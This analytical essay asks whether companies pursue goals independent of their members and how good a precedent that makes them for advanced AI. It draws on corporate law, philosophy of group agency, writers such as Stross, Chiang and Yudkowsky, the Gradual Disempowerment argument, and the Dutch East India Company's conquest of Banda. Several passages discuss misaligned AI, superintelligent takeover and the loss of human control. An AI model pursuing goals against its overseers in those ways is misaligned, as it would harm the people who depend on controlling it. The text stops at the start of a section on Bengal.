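# Companies as a precedent for advanced AI: do firms pursue goals independent of the people in them?

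## What a company is, and what it would mean for it to have its own goals

A joint-stock company, which Americans usually call a business corporation, divides its capital into transferable shares and has managers who act for many owners. Nearly all large firms in market economies take this form, and two of the earliest, the English and Dutch East India companies, governed territory as well as trading. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite companies as a precedent because, they argue, the world has lived with powerful non-human agents for four centuries. How good a precedent companies are depends partly on whose goals their actions serve.

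*Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* (Watson, 2021) borrows the example of the French car maker Peugeot from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In 2008 the firm employed 200,000 people, most of them strangers to one another, made 1.5 million cars and had revenue of €55 billion. If it closed a plant, the shareholders might gain a higher dividend, the chief executive might be protecting a bonus, and the analysts who drew up the plan might only have been doing their jobs. One can describe the closure as the work of these people, each with their own reasons, or as something Peugeot did to make money. Harari's point was that Peugeot is separate from its parts. If every car were scrapped, every manager dismissed and every share sold, the company would still exist and could borrow money and hire again. This makes it a separate entity in law, but does not settle whether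 it has any aim that is not some person's aim.

### The parts of the company form

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in the company law of every major market economy: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management delegated to a board, and ownership by investors. Perpetual existence, which most textbooks add, follows from the others. It is useful to compare a company with an ordinary partnership, in which two or more people run a business together and are personally liable for its obligations.

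Legal personality is the standing to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. In the 1613 case of Sutton's Hospital, the English judge Edward Coke described a corporation as "invisible, immortal" and existing only in the eye of the law. In *Salomon v Salomon*, the 1897 case that settled the matter for modern British companies, Lord Macnaghten held that a company is a different person from its founders even if the business, its managers and the people who take the profits stay exactly the same after incorporation.

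Legal personality lets thousands of suppliers, workers and customers each deal with one party. It also separates the company's property from that of its shareholders. A shareholder's personal creditors cannot seize the company's machines, and a shareholder cannot withdraw a share of them. Partnerships usually have a weaker version of this protection. The firm's creditors have first claim on its assets, but a partner who wants to leave, or the creditors of an insolvent partner, can force the sale of part or all of the business unless the partners have agreed otherwise.

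The difference between organizations with and without legal personality is one of degree. Armour and colleagues note that an English partnership, which lawyers commonly describe as lacking legal personality, can still have its own pool of assets, agents with authority to bind it, and the ability to go to court. They therefore treat "legal personality" as a convenient label for a bundle of rules and see no reason to infer other attributes of persons from it. The same caution applies to goals, since a dormant company with a bank account and no business is also a legal person, yet nobody would expect it to have an aim.

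Transferable shares let owners come and go without disturbing the business. When a shareholder sells shares, the company's contracts stay in its name, whereas a sole trader selling a business generally needs the other party's consent to transfer each contract. Small private companies often restrict share sales, but all the owners of a company listed on a stock exchange can change within a few years without the staff noticing.

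Limited liability is the rule that owners can lose what they invested but not their other property. Without this protection, a partner can lose a house to the firm's creditors, and so has good reason to watch the business closely. Limited liability lets a shareholder hold small stakes in fifty companies without watching any of them. Companies were large and powerful well before they had limited liability, which did not become standard for English joint-stock companies until the middle of the nineteenth century. California held shareholders personally liable until 1931.

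Companies also delegate their management. In a partnership, by default, a majority of the partners decides everyday matters and all of them must agree on fundamental ones. That would be unworkable with thousands of owners who change from day to day, so company law gives most decisions to a board of directors, which the shareholders elect and can replace. The board hires and supervises the officers who run the business. Watson argues that ever since the English East India Company acquired a permanent capital fund in 1657, directors have worked for the company's fund rather than for whoever holds the shares at the moment.

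Perpetual existence means that the company has no natural end, although it can go bankrupt or its owners can vote to wind it up. Lumen Learning's textbook page *Characteristics of Corporations* gives the usual rule that the death, withdrawal or incapacity of a shareholder, employee or officer does not interrupt the company's existence. Unlike a partnership, a company does not depend on particular people staying in it.

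Investor ownership is the part of a company's legal form that comes closest to a goal. By default, investors receive votes and profits in proportion to the capital they put in. A cooperative gives them to its suppliers or customers instead, and Germany requires some companies to seat employees on the board. The legal form therefore determines who has the strongest formal say over the company's purpose, but not what purpose they will choose.

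### What counts as an agent, and what counts as a goal

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) uses a deliberately modest definition of an agent as anything that represents how things are, has a motivating state that specifies how it would have them be, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness. According to Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, philosophers who take deliberate human action as their model find it hard to give any positive account of simpler kinds, which is a reason for starting with a modest definition.

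The standard for agency is still high enough to exclude a sunflower, which Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, compares with a simple robot. The sunflower turns reliably towards the sun, but it copes with only one kind of change. The robot sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table, so it must register each object's size, shape and position and adjust its grip and path. Pettit counts the robot as an agent because it keeps to its purpose in different circumstances. A company that tracks its sales, revises its forecasts and moves its money accordingly seems at least as flexible.

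So a company might pass the test, but we would still need to say what its goal is. People use "the company's goal" to mean three different things, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

A company's goal can mean the purpose that a law or charter sets for it. Some American states offer a "public benefit" form, in which investors commit the company to a named social objective alongside their own return. The law is less clear for ordinary companies. William Allen, a former Delaware judge whom Watson discusses, described two long-competing conceptions of the company. In the first, the company is its shareholders' property and exists to advance their purposes, chiefly their wealth. In the second, it is a social institution to which the state has granted privileges for the general good, and its directors owe something to everyone it affects. Watson takes a position between the two,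 arguing that directors should increase the value of the capital fund and look after employees and customers as far as that helps increase it.

Another is an aim that the members state. ("Members" here means shareholders, directors, managers and employees, though in company law it usually means only shareholders.) For example, a chief executive announces that the company is committed to sustainability, and perhaps means it. Watson doubts that a company can be said to "care" about sustainability, since she expects boards to pursue it only as far as it pays.

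In the remaining sense of the phrase, a company's goal is whatever aim best predicts what it will do, regardless of its documents and announcements. This follows a test that List takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it did makes its behaviour "usefully and voluminously predictable". A company that pledges on its website to keep rivers clean but picks the cheaper, dirtier process at every plant has, in this sense, the goal of low cost.

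Independence is an interesting question only for goals in the predictive sense. A written purpose outlasts the people who wrote it because the document survives, and a stated aim seems to belong to the people who state it. If companies have goals of their own, the evidence must be a pattern of behaviour that can't be traced back to what the people involved wanted, which is hard to establish. List notes that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" may be mere shorthand for the intentions of its managers, directors or shareholders. A forecast based on that shorthand would be just as accurate. List rejects this reading and holds that companies can be group agents, meaning organised groups that form their own judgements and aims and act on them as a unit.

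### Four senses of "independent"

The claim that a company's goal is independent of its people can mean at least four things. The labels in the table were chosen for this reference; lawyers and philosophers do not use them as a set.

| Sense | What it means | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The company pursues something that most or all of its members do not want | A shop opens every Sunday although the owner, the manager and the staff would all rather close, each supposing that the others want it open |
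| Persistence | The company's aim survives the replacement of its members | A bakery that set out to sell cheap bread still does so after everyone from the early days has retired |
| Resistance | The company's aim holds out against members who try to change it | A new chief executive tells the branches to stop pushing extended warranties, and a year later they are still pushing them |
| Self-sufficiency | The company can pursue its aim without human decisions or labour | An online shop takes orders, adjusts prices and pays suppliers through a holiday week with nobody at work |

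A company can have any one of these without the rest. The bakery may have only persistence: each new recruit likes the idea of cheap bread, the owners could drop the goal tomorrow, and the bread still depends on people to bake it. The Sunday shop shows divergence without resistance, since one frank conversation would close it.

In the warranty example, by contrast, many members of the company hold the aim that prevails over the chief executive's, because branch staff earn commission on warranties and want to keep selling them. That aim may disappear if the commission or the staff change. The online shop runs by itself for a week exactly as its owner wants, and the owner can switch it off from a phone.

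Persistence and self-sufficiency are the easiest pair to confuse, because a company that outlives all its founders can look as if it doesn't need people. On Pettit's account, a company can replace all its members but still needs members in order to act. He holds that its procedures for updating its plans must keep working through changes of personnel, which is persistence or something close to it. He also holds that a human group agent acts only because its members, including shareholders at the annual meeting and workers on the shop floor, go along with what their roles require. They may do so unwillingly (his example is a worker whose alternative is starvation), but they do it knowingly, unlike the cells in a body.

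### Delegation to people and to machines

What economists call the principal-agent problem explains much of what looks like a company pursuing its own goals. A principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot fully see or control what the agent does. Armour and colleagues trace most of company law to three such conflicts: between managers and shareholders, between controlling and minority shareholders, and between shareholders and outsiders such as creditors and employees. In each conflict, somebody wants the outcome. A manager who buys up rivals to run a larger company is acting against the owners' interests, but the goal is the manager's own. This counts as divergence as defined above only if most of the other members also object, and even then the goal comes from a person.

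The word "agent" has two meanings here. In economics and law it means someone who acts on another's behalf, while in List's sense it means anything that pursues aims in light of what it registers. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, is meant to be both. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes systems that accept an open-ended goal, plan how to reach it, and carry out the plan with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. Lawyers have already begun to ask whether such systems could replace a company's managers.

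Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want. Kolt illustrates the difficulty with an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the system should check with the user, and whether it may delegate part of the work. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that the mismatch grows as the system's surroundings become more changeable and the software learns more, because the user can specify less of what they want in advance.

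*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats AI alignment as the principal-agent problem under another name, because the designer writes an incomplete objective and the system pursues it as written. The parallel is close, but the remedies may not carry over. A company's board can threaten a wayward manager with dismissal or a lawsuit and expect the threat to influence the manager. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law disciplines human agents by making them liable for misconduct, and warns against assuming that a software agent is equivalent to a human one. Kolt similarly doubts that incentives and monitoring will work when an agent acts at great speed and nobody can interpret its decisions.

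## The arguments that compare companies with advanced AI

People who compare companies with AI draw at least four different conclusions, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the rest.

- Existence: powerful agents that are not human beings already exist, so an advanced AI would not be the first.
- Harm: such agents can hurt people simply by pursuing their goals, without any malice.
- Survival: people have lived alongside companies for centuries and have grown richer, so advanced AI need not be a catastrophe.
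- Governance: the law has kept companies more or less in check, so it can do the same for AI.

The other three claims depend on the existence claim. If "Peugeot" is only a name for what its managers and shareholders do, then the history of companies is a history of people, and we can learn little from it about machines with their own aims.

The claim that companies cause harm and the claim that societies survive them are based on the same record, but they lead to opposite forecasts about AI. Both can be true of companies, since a chemical firm can poison a river and still help make the country rich. If companies closely resemble advanced AI, their record suggests damage that societies can absorb, which is poor support for a warning about human extinction. If the resemblance is loose, companies aren't a good precedent for either the warning or the reassurance.

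Using companies as a warning about AI takes less evidence than using them as reassurance. A single company that did great harm without anyone intending it is enough to show that this can happen. To be reassured, we would need to know what limited the damage companies did and whether the same limits would apply to AI. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay in the online magazine Edge, describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good. It offers this as a reason to expect something better from AI than the nightmare shown in films, but it doesn't explain what limited the damage.

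Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, noticed that people who accept the comparison tend to draw different conclusions from it depending on their politics. Some decide that companies need far tighter control, and others that AI is nothing to worry about. He addressed his own video to people who hope to learn how to control AI from how societies control companies.

### Companies as artificial creatures and slow AIs

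The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) made the existence claim very literally in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He took his definition of an agent from a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It is even broader than List's, requiring only that something perceive its surroundings and act on them, so a company easily qualifies. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most in the minds and skills of its staff. Some of its reasoning follows set business processes, and some begins with one person's decision, which colleagues then check against the company's priorities.

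Kuipers thought that independence comes in degrees. In his view, a tiny company is indistinguishable from the people who set it up, while a firm the size of Apple or General Motors is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. He argued that Apple could not have dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two were the same agent. Kuipers accepted that the dismissal could be described as office politics among senior managers, but replied that the politics was also how Apple made its decision, much as competing signals in a brain settle which nerve cell fires.

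Jobs's removal shows that Apple was distinct from its founder, but a tennis club can also expel its founder, and nobody would infer that the club had a will apart from the members who voted. Apple's goals would have diverged from those of its people only if it had acted against the wishes of most of them, and the managers who removed Jobs presumably wanted him gone. Kuipers comes closer to describing a company that resists the people in it when he writes that checks and balances prevent even a founder or a board member from substantially changing a company's priorities. But there too, the obstacle may be the other people on the board.

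Kuipers's version of the harm claim relies on natural selection. Companies that fail to gather and protect wealth disappear, so the survivors behave as if they had a drive to survive. A robot may have no such drive, because people design it. Kuipers considered the risk of a robot takeover very small and feared instead that people might end up like dairy cows, subjugated but in no danger of extinction. He also thought that a company has no conscience, since it can't feel shame or guilt, and suggested that it might draw on the moral sense of its staff instead of suppressing it. He believed American law allows this, as long as directors can justify it by the long-term interests of the shareholders.

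At the end of 2017, two science fiction writers made the comparison for a general audience. One of them, Charles Stross, described companies as very old and very slow AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year the British government began to let anyone register a company for a fee. He likened them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues its only goal, making paperclips, until it has used up everything its makers need. According to Stross, each company has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, and all companies have a shared implicit goal, which is revenue. Without revenue, he argued, a company goes bust or a larger one takes it over.

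Stross's main example was the car industry. Mass motoring needs fuel pipelines, wide roads and sprawling suburbs, so car makers paid lobbyists, and sometimes bribes, to get laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Stross put deaths from car accidents at about 1.25 million a year and called them a side effect of the push to sell new cars. He credited regulators with seat belts and crumple zones, but he thought they fail in two common ways. They may come from the industry they oversee and keep serving it, which political scientists call regulatory capture. They may also act too slowly. By the time the European Union's rule on website cookie notices took effect in 2011, advertisers had other ways to track people, and Uber had traded for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

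Selection of this kind would make the pursuit of revenue persist through changes of staff, because firms that neglected revenue would go out of business. But this selection happens across a market, and it doesn't require any single company to have an aim that its people lack. Someone wanted each step in the car story, whether a manufacturer, a lobbyist or a minister with shares in motorway builders. Stross conceded that existing companies also serve "the desire of whoever is currently in the driving seat".

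Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) started with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and might end up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this yet never consider whether it was a good idea. He called the missing ability insight, and observed that companies lack it too. The people who run them presumably have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it, and they learn to replace their own idea of "good" with whatever the market decides. He concluded that technology billionaires who feared runaway AI had imagined something like their own businesses, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was the more pressing problem.

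Chiang made the harm claim about companies while denying that fears of superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) reflect a real threat. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to this in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and a future superintelligence would both pursue their goals without caring about everything people value. Everyone at Facebook, he wrote, knows that friends enjoy meeting offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. He argued that this similarity does not show that the AI danger is imaginary, just as calling the stars the real fusion plants would not show that fusion power is impossible. He also pointed out that the worry began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, neither of whom was a Silicon Valley executive.

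Alexander is right about the logic, though some of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's main subject, capitalism. Chiang later restated his case by treating AI as a tool of companies, so that it does not depend on any likeness between the two. Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, quotes him asking how to keep AI from serving as "capital's willing executioners", software that helps companies cut costs at their workers' expense.

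The political theorist David Runciman extended the comparison to states in *The Handover* (2023). He says that people began building the robots that now rule the world a few hundred years ago, and that we call them states and corporations. According to the New Statesman (2023), he considers them artificial because they use impersonal mechanisms to act on a scale far beyond the individual. Smith's *Cyborgs Old & New* traces the idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes and describes the mechanism as bureaucratic routine, which leaves officials and employees little room for spontaneity. A review quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* likens Runciman's state to a general AI with many functions and the company to a narrow one with particular purposes.

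Runciman combines all four claims. He argues that states and companies have made people richer, safer and healthier, that they may yet destroy us, and that they are our best means of restraining AI. According to Kirkus Reviews, he describes them as "both like and unlike AIs" and thinks AI is unlikely to master the world without their guidance. Smith admired the book but warned that states and companies already use AI in ways that undermine freedom and look unlikely to contain it. Donohoe (2023), then an Irish government minister, wanted a fuller treatment of the point that neither states nor corporations exist independently of voters or shareholders. That point deserved more attention because the existence claim depends on it. A routine can persist after every clerk it binds has left and still be something that people wrote and could rewrite.

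The governance claim has a narrower, legal form. Lawmakers gave companies legal personality because it was useful, so they could perhaps do the same for AI systems. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons for creating legal persons, such as accountability or simpler administration, from reasons based on the entity's moral worth and autonomy. He considers neither kind sufficient yet for AI. Even if lawmakers did grant AI systems legal personality, a right to sue a system would not by itself restrain it, and Stross's examples suggest that lawmakers struggle to keep up even with slow-moving companies.

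### How closely the features match

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could far exceed ours. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing group, and quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts than people can. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, says companies are closest to the collective kind. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because these jobs divide into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

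Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, went into more detail in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Almost any two things are alike to some degree, so he asked which particular abilities of a superintelligence companies have in full. He accepted that companies, because they consist of people, have general intelligence and strategic awareness and can model other people well enough to deceive them. He also found differences, but some are more certain than others because he was comparing real companies with a machine that nobody had built.

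**Thinking speed.** Checking 10,000 invoices at three minutes each would take one clerk 500 hours, but 50 clerks could split the work and finish in ten hours, and 500 clerks could finish in one. Forecasting a company's bank balance for each of the next 120 months, by hand at five minutes a month, can't be split this way because each month starts from the closing balance of the month before. The forecast would take ten hours however many clerks the company assigned. Most real projects mix the two kinds of work. If *s* hours must happen in sequence and *p* hours can be shared among *n* people, the job takes *s* + *p*/*n* hours, so hiring more people can't bring it below *s* hours.

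Miles describes this as the difference between throughput, or how much work gets done in a given time, and latency, or how long a single piece takes. Companies have enormous throughput, but their latency is never lower than that of their people and is often much higher. He thinks this is a large part of why they can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. Software that worked a thousand times faster than the clerk would finish the forecast in 36 seconds. This difference in speed already exists for many tasks, and it weakens both the survival and governance claims.

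**The best single idea.** Yudkowsky imagined a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. It could hire the strongest player available, but it would not play much better than that player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet team open to the whole world, and won. Miles made a simple model of the problem. Each person offers one suggestion, whose quality averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of suggestions fall between 80 and 120. The company always picks the best one. If the suggestions are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the expected quality of the winner is:

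| People making suggestions | Expected quality of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

Miles's own figures, from a simulation, are lower (about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand), but they level off in the same way. The first nine extra people add 31 points, and the last 900 add only 15. Even this overstates what companies can do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers do not always recognise the best one. Miles's example was the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, and a committee of human players would almost certainly have rejected it, but it did much to win AlphaGo the game.

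The model leaves out what people achieve by building on one another's work. A reader of the AISafety.info article argued that an organisation's structure might combine many ordinary minds into something like a greater one. This seems right for some tasks, and Yudkowsky accepts that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. He thinks business strategy is more like Go, since outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following.

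**Copying.** New companies are easy to register, and companies can split and merge, which people cannot. But if most of a company's knowledge is in the heads of its staff, as Kuipers says, a new company starts without it. A coffee chain that opens a thousand branches has to recruit and train a thousand sets of staff. An AI system, unlike a company, is a computer file, so a copy has all the skills of the original as soon as there is a machine to run it on.

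**Internal unity.** The people in a company want different things. Yudkowsky observes that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble. Even if a company would gain from the murder of a rival's chief executive, the employees who arranged it would risk prison and receive only part of the benefit. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") treats companies as AIs made out of people, and finds them good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence would instead consist of perfectly cooperative copies of itself, though copies with different tasks and information might well get in each other's way. Whether or not he is right about AI, companies' internal disagreements are one reason their harms have had limits, and also a reason to doubt that a company has a single goal at all.

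**Self-improvement.** A company can reorganise or buy better computers, but it can't redesign the brains that do most of its thinking. Yudkowsky adds that few companies try very hard to improve themselves. Hardly any have set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, by contrast, counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. On that view, we already live with intelligences that improve themselves, and nothing terrible has followed. Chiang questions the AI side of the comparison. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argues that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design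 ever better programs without end, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. If he is right, companies and AI differ less in self-improvement, though they still differ in speed and copying.

**Reliance on human parts.** Yudkowsky points out that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. A company needs their cooperation for everything it does, and each of them has a body, a family and a legal position to protect. The law relies on this when it threatens a director with prison, so the governance claim applies to AI only to the extent that there is still a person to threaten. Companies' need for people may not last. Stross said that a company keeps each employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. Kuipers imagined the end point, a company with no human workers or even shareholders,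 perhaps in finance. Such a company would be self-sufficient, as no company in the historical record has been. Lawmakers have since begun to consider companies run by AI.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this dependence. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately control them, for example through voting and consumer choices, and partly because these institutions cannot work without people. A firm that treats its workers badly enough will lose them. A government that lives on taxes has a reason to want a healthy and educated population, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they might refuse.

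AI that can do these jobs more cheaply would gradually remove the dependence. Each replacement would make sense to whoever made it, and companies that held back would lose business to competitors that automated. Deliberate control would weaken as well, because people who no longer earn wages have less to spend and so less influence on what companies produce. Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others. Companies that had grown rich by automating could pay for lobbying and media that favoured more automation, and a government that drew its revenue from those companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers rely less on taxpayers and are often less answerable to them.

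Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions they live under, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Their argument does not require an AI to rebel or AI abilities to jump suddenly. If they are right, the survival claim has a serious gap, because we can't infer from four centuries of companies that needed people how companies would behave if they no longer needed them.

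The obvious objection is that people would still own the companies. Shareholders receive dividends and elect the board without working for the firm, and they could continue to do so if every employee were a machine. But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it, so it is only as secure as the state is responsive to people. Many people also own few shares or none. Owners who leave every decision to software may, after some years, no longer understand the business well enough to use their votes.

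AI might also strengthen people's control. If everyone had a capable assistant loyal to them, citizens could follow much more closely what companies and governments were doing, and organise against it. This seems to me a substantial point, but loyal assistants don't remove the pressure of competition. A manager whose AI does exactly what she asks may still have to replace her staff if a rival has already done so.

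Another objection is that usefulness cannot be the only reason institutions treat people well, because societies look after many people whose labour they do not need, including the very old and the severely disabled. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that it is one of the reasons. The people who decide on pensions and disability benefits are also human, with parents and their own old age to think about. There is no precedent for an institution in which none of the decision-makers are in that position.

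Kuipers was more hopeful about competition in 2012. He thought selection might eventually favour companies that behave responsibly, because selfish behaviour wastes resources on attack and defence and leaves everyone poorer. His example was higher pay for car factory workers, which reduced profits a little but created a much larger class of customers. This worked because the workers also bought the cars they made. A company that sold mainly to other automated companies would not have this reason to pay anyone well.

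## The Dutch and English East India Companies

The Dutch and English East India Companies are the best evidence that companies can change people's lives on the scale that wars and governments do. The Dutch company destroyed the society of an island group to control the supply of nutmeg. The English company began by sending a few ships to Java for pepper and ended up taxing and governing much of India. Both were chartered companies, created by state grants that gave each a monopoly of its country's trade with Asia. Both kept letters and minutes, so historians can often tell who wanted a particular conquest and who objected.

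### The Dutch charter and the investors' money

In the seven years from 1595, merchants in several Dutch cities sent 80 ships to Asia in separate ventures, most of which paid well. Rivalry between the cities weakened the Dutch against Spain, Portugal and England, so the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, pressed the merchants to merge. The States General chartered the merged company on 20 March 1602 (English text in Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). The charter barred all other Dutch ships from sailing east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan for 21 years. The company could make agreements with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, keep troops and appoint governors and judges. The troops, governors and judges swore loyalty to both the States General and the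 company.

Seventeen directors from six local branches, called chambers, ran the Dutch company, and the States General settled important matters they could not agree on. When a director died, the provincial government chose his successor from three names put forward by the other directors. Ordinary shareholders had no say in the choice. The directors received 1 per cent of the cost of fitting out each fleet and 1 per cent of what the return cargoes earned, so a large and expensive fleet could pay them well even if it made little profit.

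*The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) shows that the Dutch East India Company acquired the features of the modern corporate legal form at different times over 21 years, though popular histories often date them all to 1602. Shareholders had limited liability from the start, but their capital was not yet permanent. The founders expected each expedition to pay for the next, and after ten years the company was to close its accounts and return everyone's money.

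War upset this plan. Ships that stayed in Asia to fight the Spanish and Portuguese brought no spices home, and by 1609 the fighting cost more than 400,000 guilders a year, which sales barely covered. Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded the second fleet, urged the company to set up a permanent base in Asia and asked the States General to cancel the liquidation due in 1612. Isaac le Maire, a former director, objected that this would be illegal and unfair to shareholders. The directors tried to placate investors with dividends worth 162.5 per cent of their original stake, but were short of cash and offered most of the dividends in spices, which many shareholders refused. In July 1612 the States General let the company ignore the deadline. From then on, investors who wanted their money back had to find someone to buy their shares.

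The directors' liability lasted longer. They borrowed for the company in their own names, and in 1611 officials in the province of Zeeland threatened the local directors with prison over unpaid import duties. By 1623 the company owed more than 8 million guilders, enough to bankrupt all of them. One chamber had already begun to issue bonds signed by its bookkeepers, without the usual pledge of the signer's person and goods. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors declared that lenders had no claim on whoever signed a bond. In an earlier paper, *An Admiralty for Asia* (2010), the three historians had dated limited liability to 1602, but they changed their minds after studying surviving bonds. Schalk, Gelderblom and Jonker, in *Negotiating the Asiatic Route*, reach the same conclusion from the ledgers of the small Enkhuizen chamber.

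Heavy military spending came before permanent capital and helped to create it, so any claim that the company form caused the company's wars has to account for this order of events. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* describes the decision of 1612 as state intervention that overruled shareholders' rights, although later profits made up for their loss of control. Many shareholders wanted their money back, while the directors and the States General wanted a lasting military presence in Asia. This was a conflict between principals and agents, with the state on the agents' side, and the company was pursuing a goal that its directors wanted.

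### Jayakarta and the Banda Islands

Jan Pieterszoon Coen was running the company's trading post at Bantam, on Java, when he asked for a permanent base in 1614. The board refused at first for lack of money. In November 1615 it accepted a plan from the Amsterdam directors to send more silver, buy up all the spices before the English could, and use the extra sales to pay for Coen's base. The company then doubled its silver shipments, and between December 1618 and December 1621 it sent out 66 ships. Coen captured Jayakarta (now Jakarta) in 1619, renamed it Batavia and made it the company's headquarters in Asia.

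The Banda Islands, about 2,500 kilometres to the east, were then the only place where nutmeg and mace grew. The Dutch wanted to be the only buyers, but the Bandanese wanted to sell to whoever paid most. The directors ordered Admiral Pieter Verhoef to win the spice islands "either by treaty or by force" (quoted in Macmillan's *Merchant Kings*). Bandanese leaders killed him in an ambush in 1609. They also signed agreements under duress, then broke them by trading with English and Asian merchants.

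The directors' plans grew harsher over the next few years, as Loth (1995) records in *Armed Incidents and Unpaid Bills*. Secret instructions of 1612 proposed cutting off the islands' trade with Java, destroying some of the nutmeg trees and killing anyone who resisted. In 1614 the directors considered conquering the islands, killing the leading inhabitants, driving out the rest and bringing in other people to work there. The policy therefore already existed when Coen sailed for Banda in early 1621 with 19 ships, 1,655 Dutch soldiers and 286 Japanese mercenaries.

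Coen's men took the main island, Lontor, within two days. Its leaders accepted his terms, but most of the people fled to the hills and some kept fighting. His officers tortured the leaders until they confessed to a conspiracy, and mercenaries beheaded 24 of them. The company deported hundreds of others to Batavia and burned villages to force the remaining islanders to surrender. Many starved or threw themselves from cliffs.

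Estimates of the toll depend partly on which people they count. Coen reported that about 2,500 had died "of hunger and misery or by the sword". The historian Hans Straver estimates that a similar number died of famine and disease on Lontor, which had a population of 4,500 to 5,000, that another 50 to 100 died in the fighting, and that about 1,700 were enslaved. Writers often put the population of all the islands at 15,000 and the number of survivors at about 1,000. Histori Bersama's *Jan Pieterszoon Coen's attempt to commit genocide on the Bandanese has failed* disputes the usual conclusion that almost everyone died, because many Bandanese were away when the fleet came and others escaped. Their descendants still live elsewhere in the Moluccas. By any of these counts, Bandanese society on the islands had ended, and the company turned the land into nutmeg plantations worked by slaves.

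When the news reached the directors, they wrote that milder means would have been better and that such punishment would produce awe but no goodwill, but they did not reverse it. Steven van der Hagen, an experienced commander who favoured gentler treatment of the islanders, had led the opposition to Coen's reappointment in 1621, but most directors sided with Coen. So the company kept its aim despite opposition from some of its members because more powerful members shared it.

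Banda is better evidence of persistence. The directors wrote down their monopoly policy in 1609, and it outlasted both them and Coen, who died in 1629. On other islands, the company regularly sent expeditions to cut down clove trees that might supply rivals. The local administrations in the spice islands often ran at a loss, yet the company kept them for generations. But mace could sell in Amsterdam for two or three hundred times what the company paid for it, so the policy may have lasted simply because every generation of directors liked the profits.

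### The conquest of Bengal

The English company was much weaker than its Dutch rival at first. The Dutch company had nearly ten times as much starting capital and sent twice as many ships, according to *Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (Ruef, 2015). The English company became a territorial power on a large scale only in the mid-eighteenth century, in Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal Empire.

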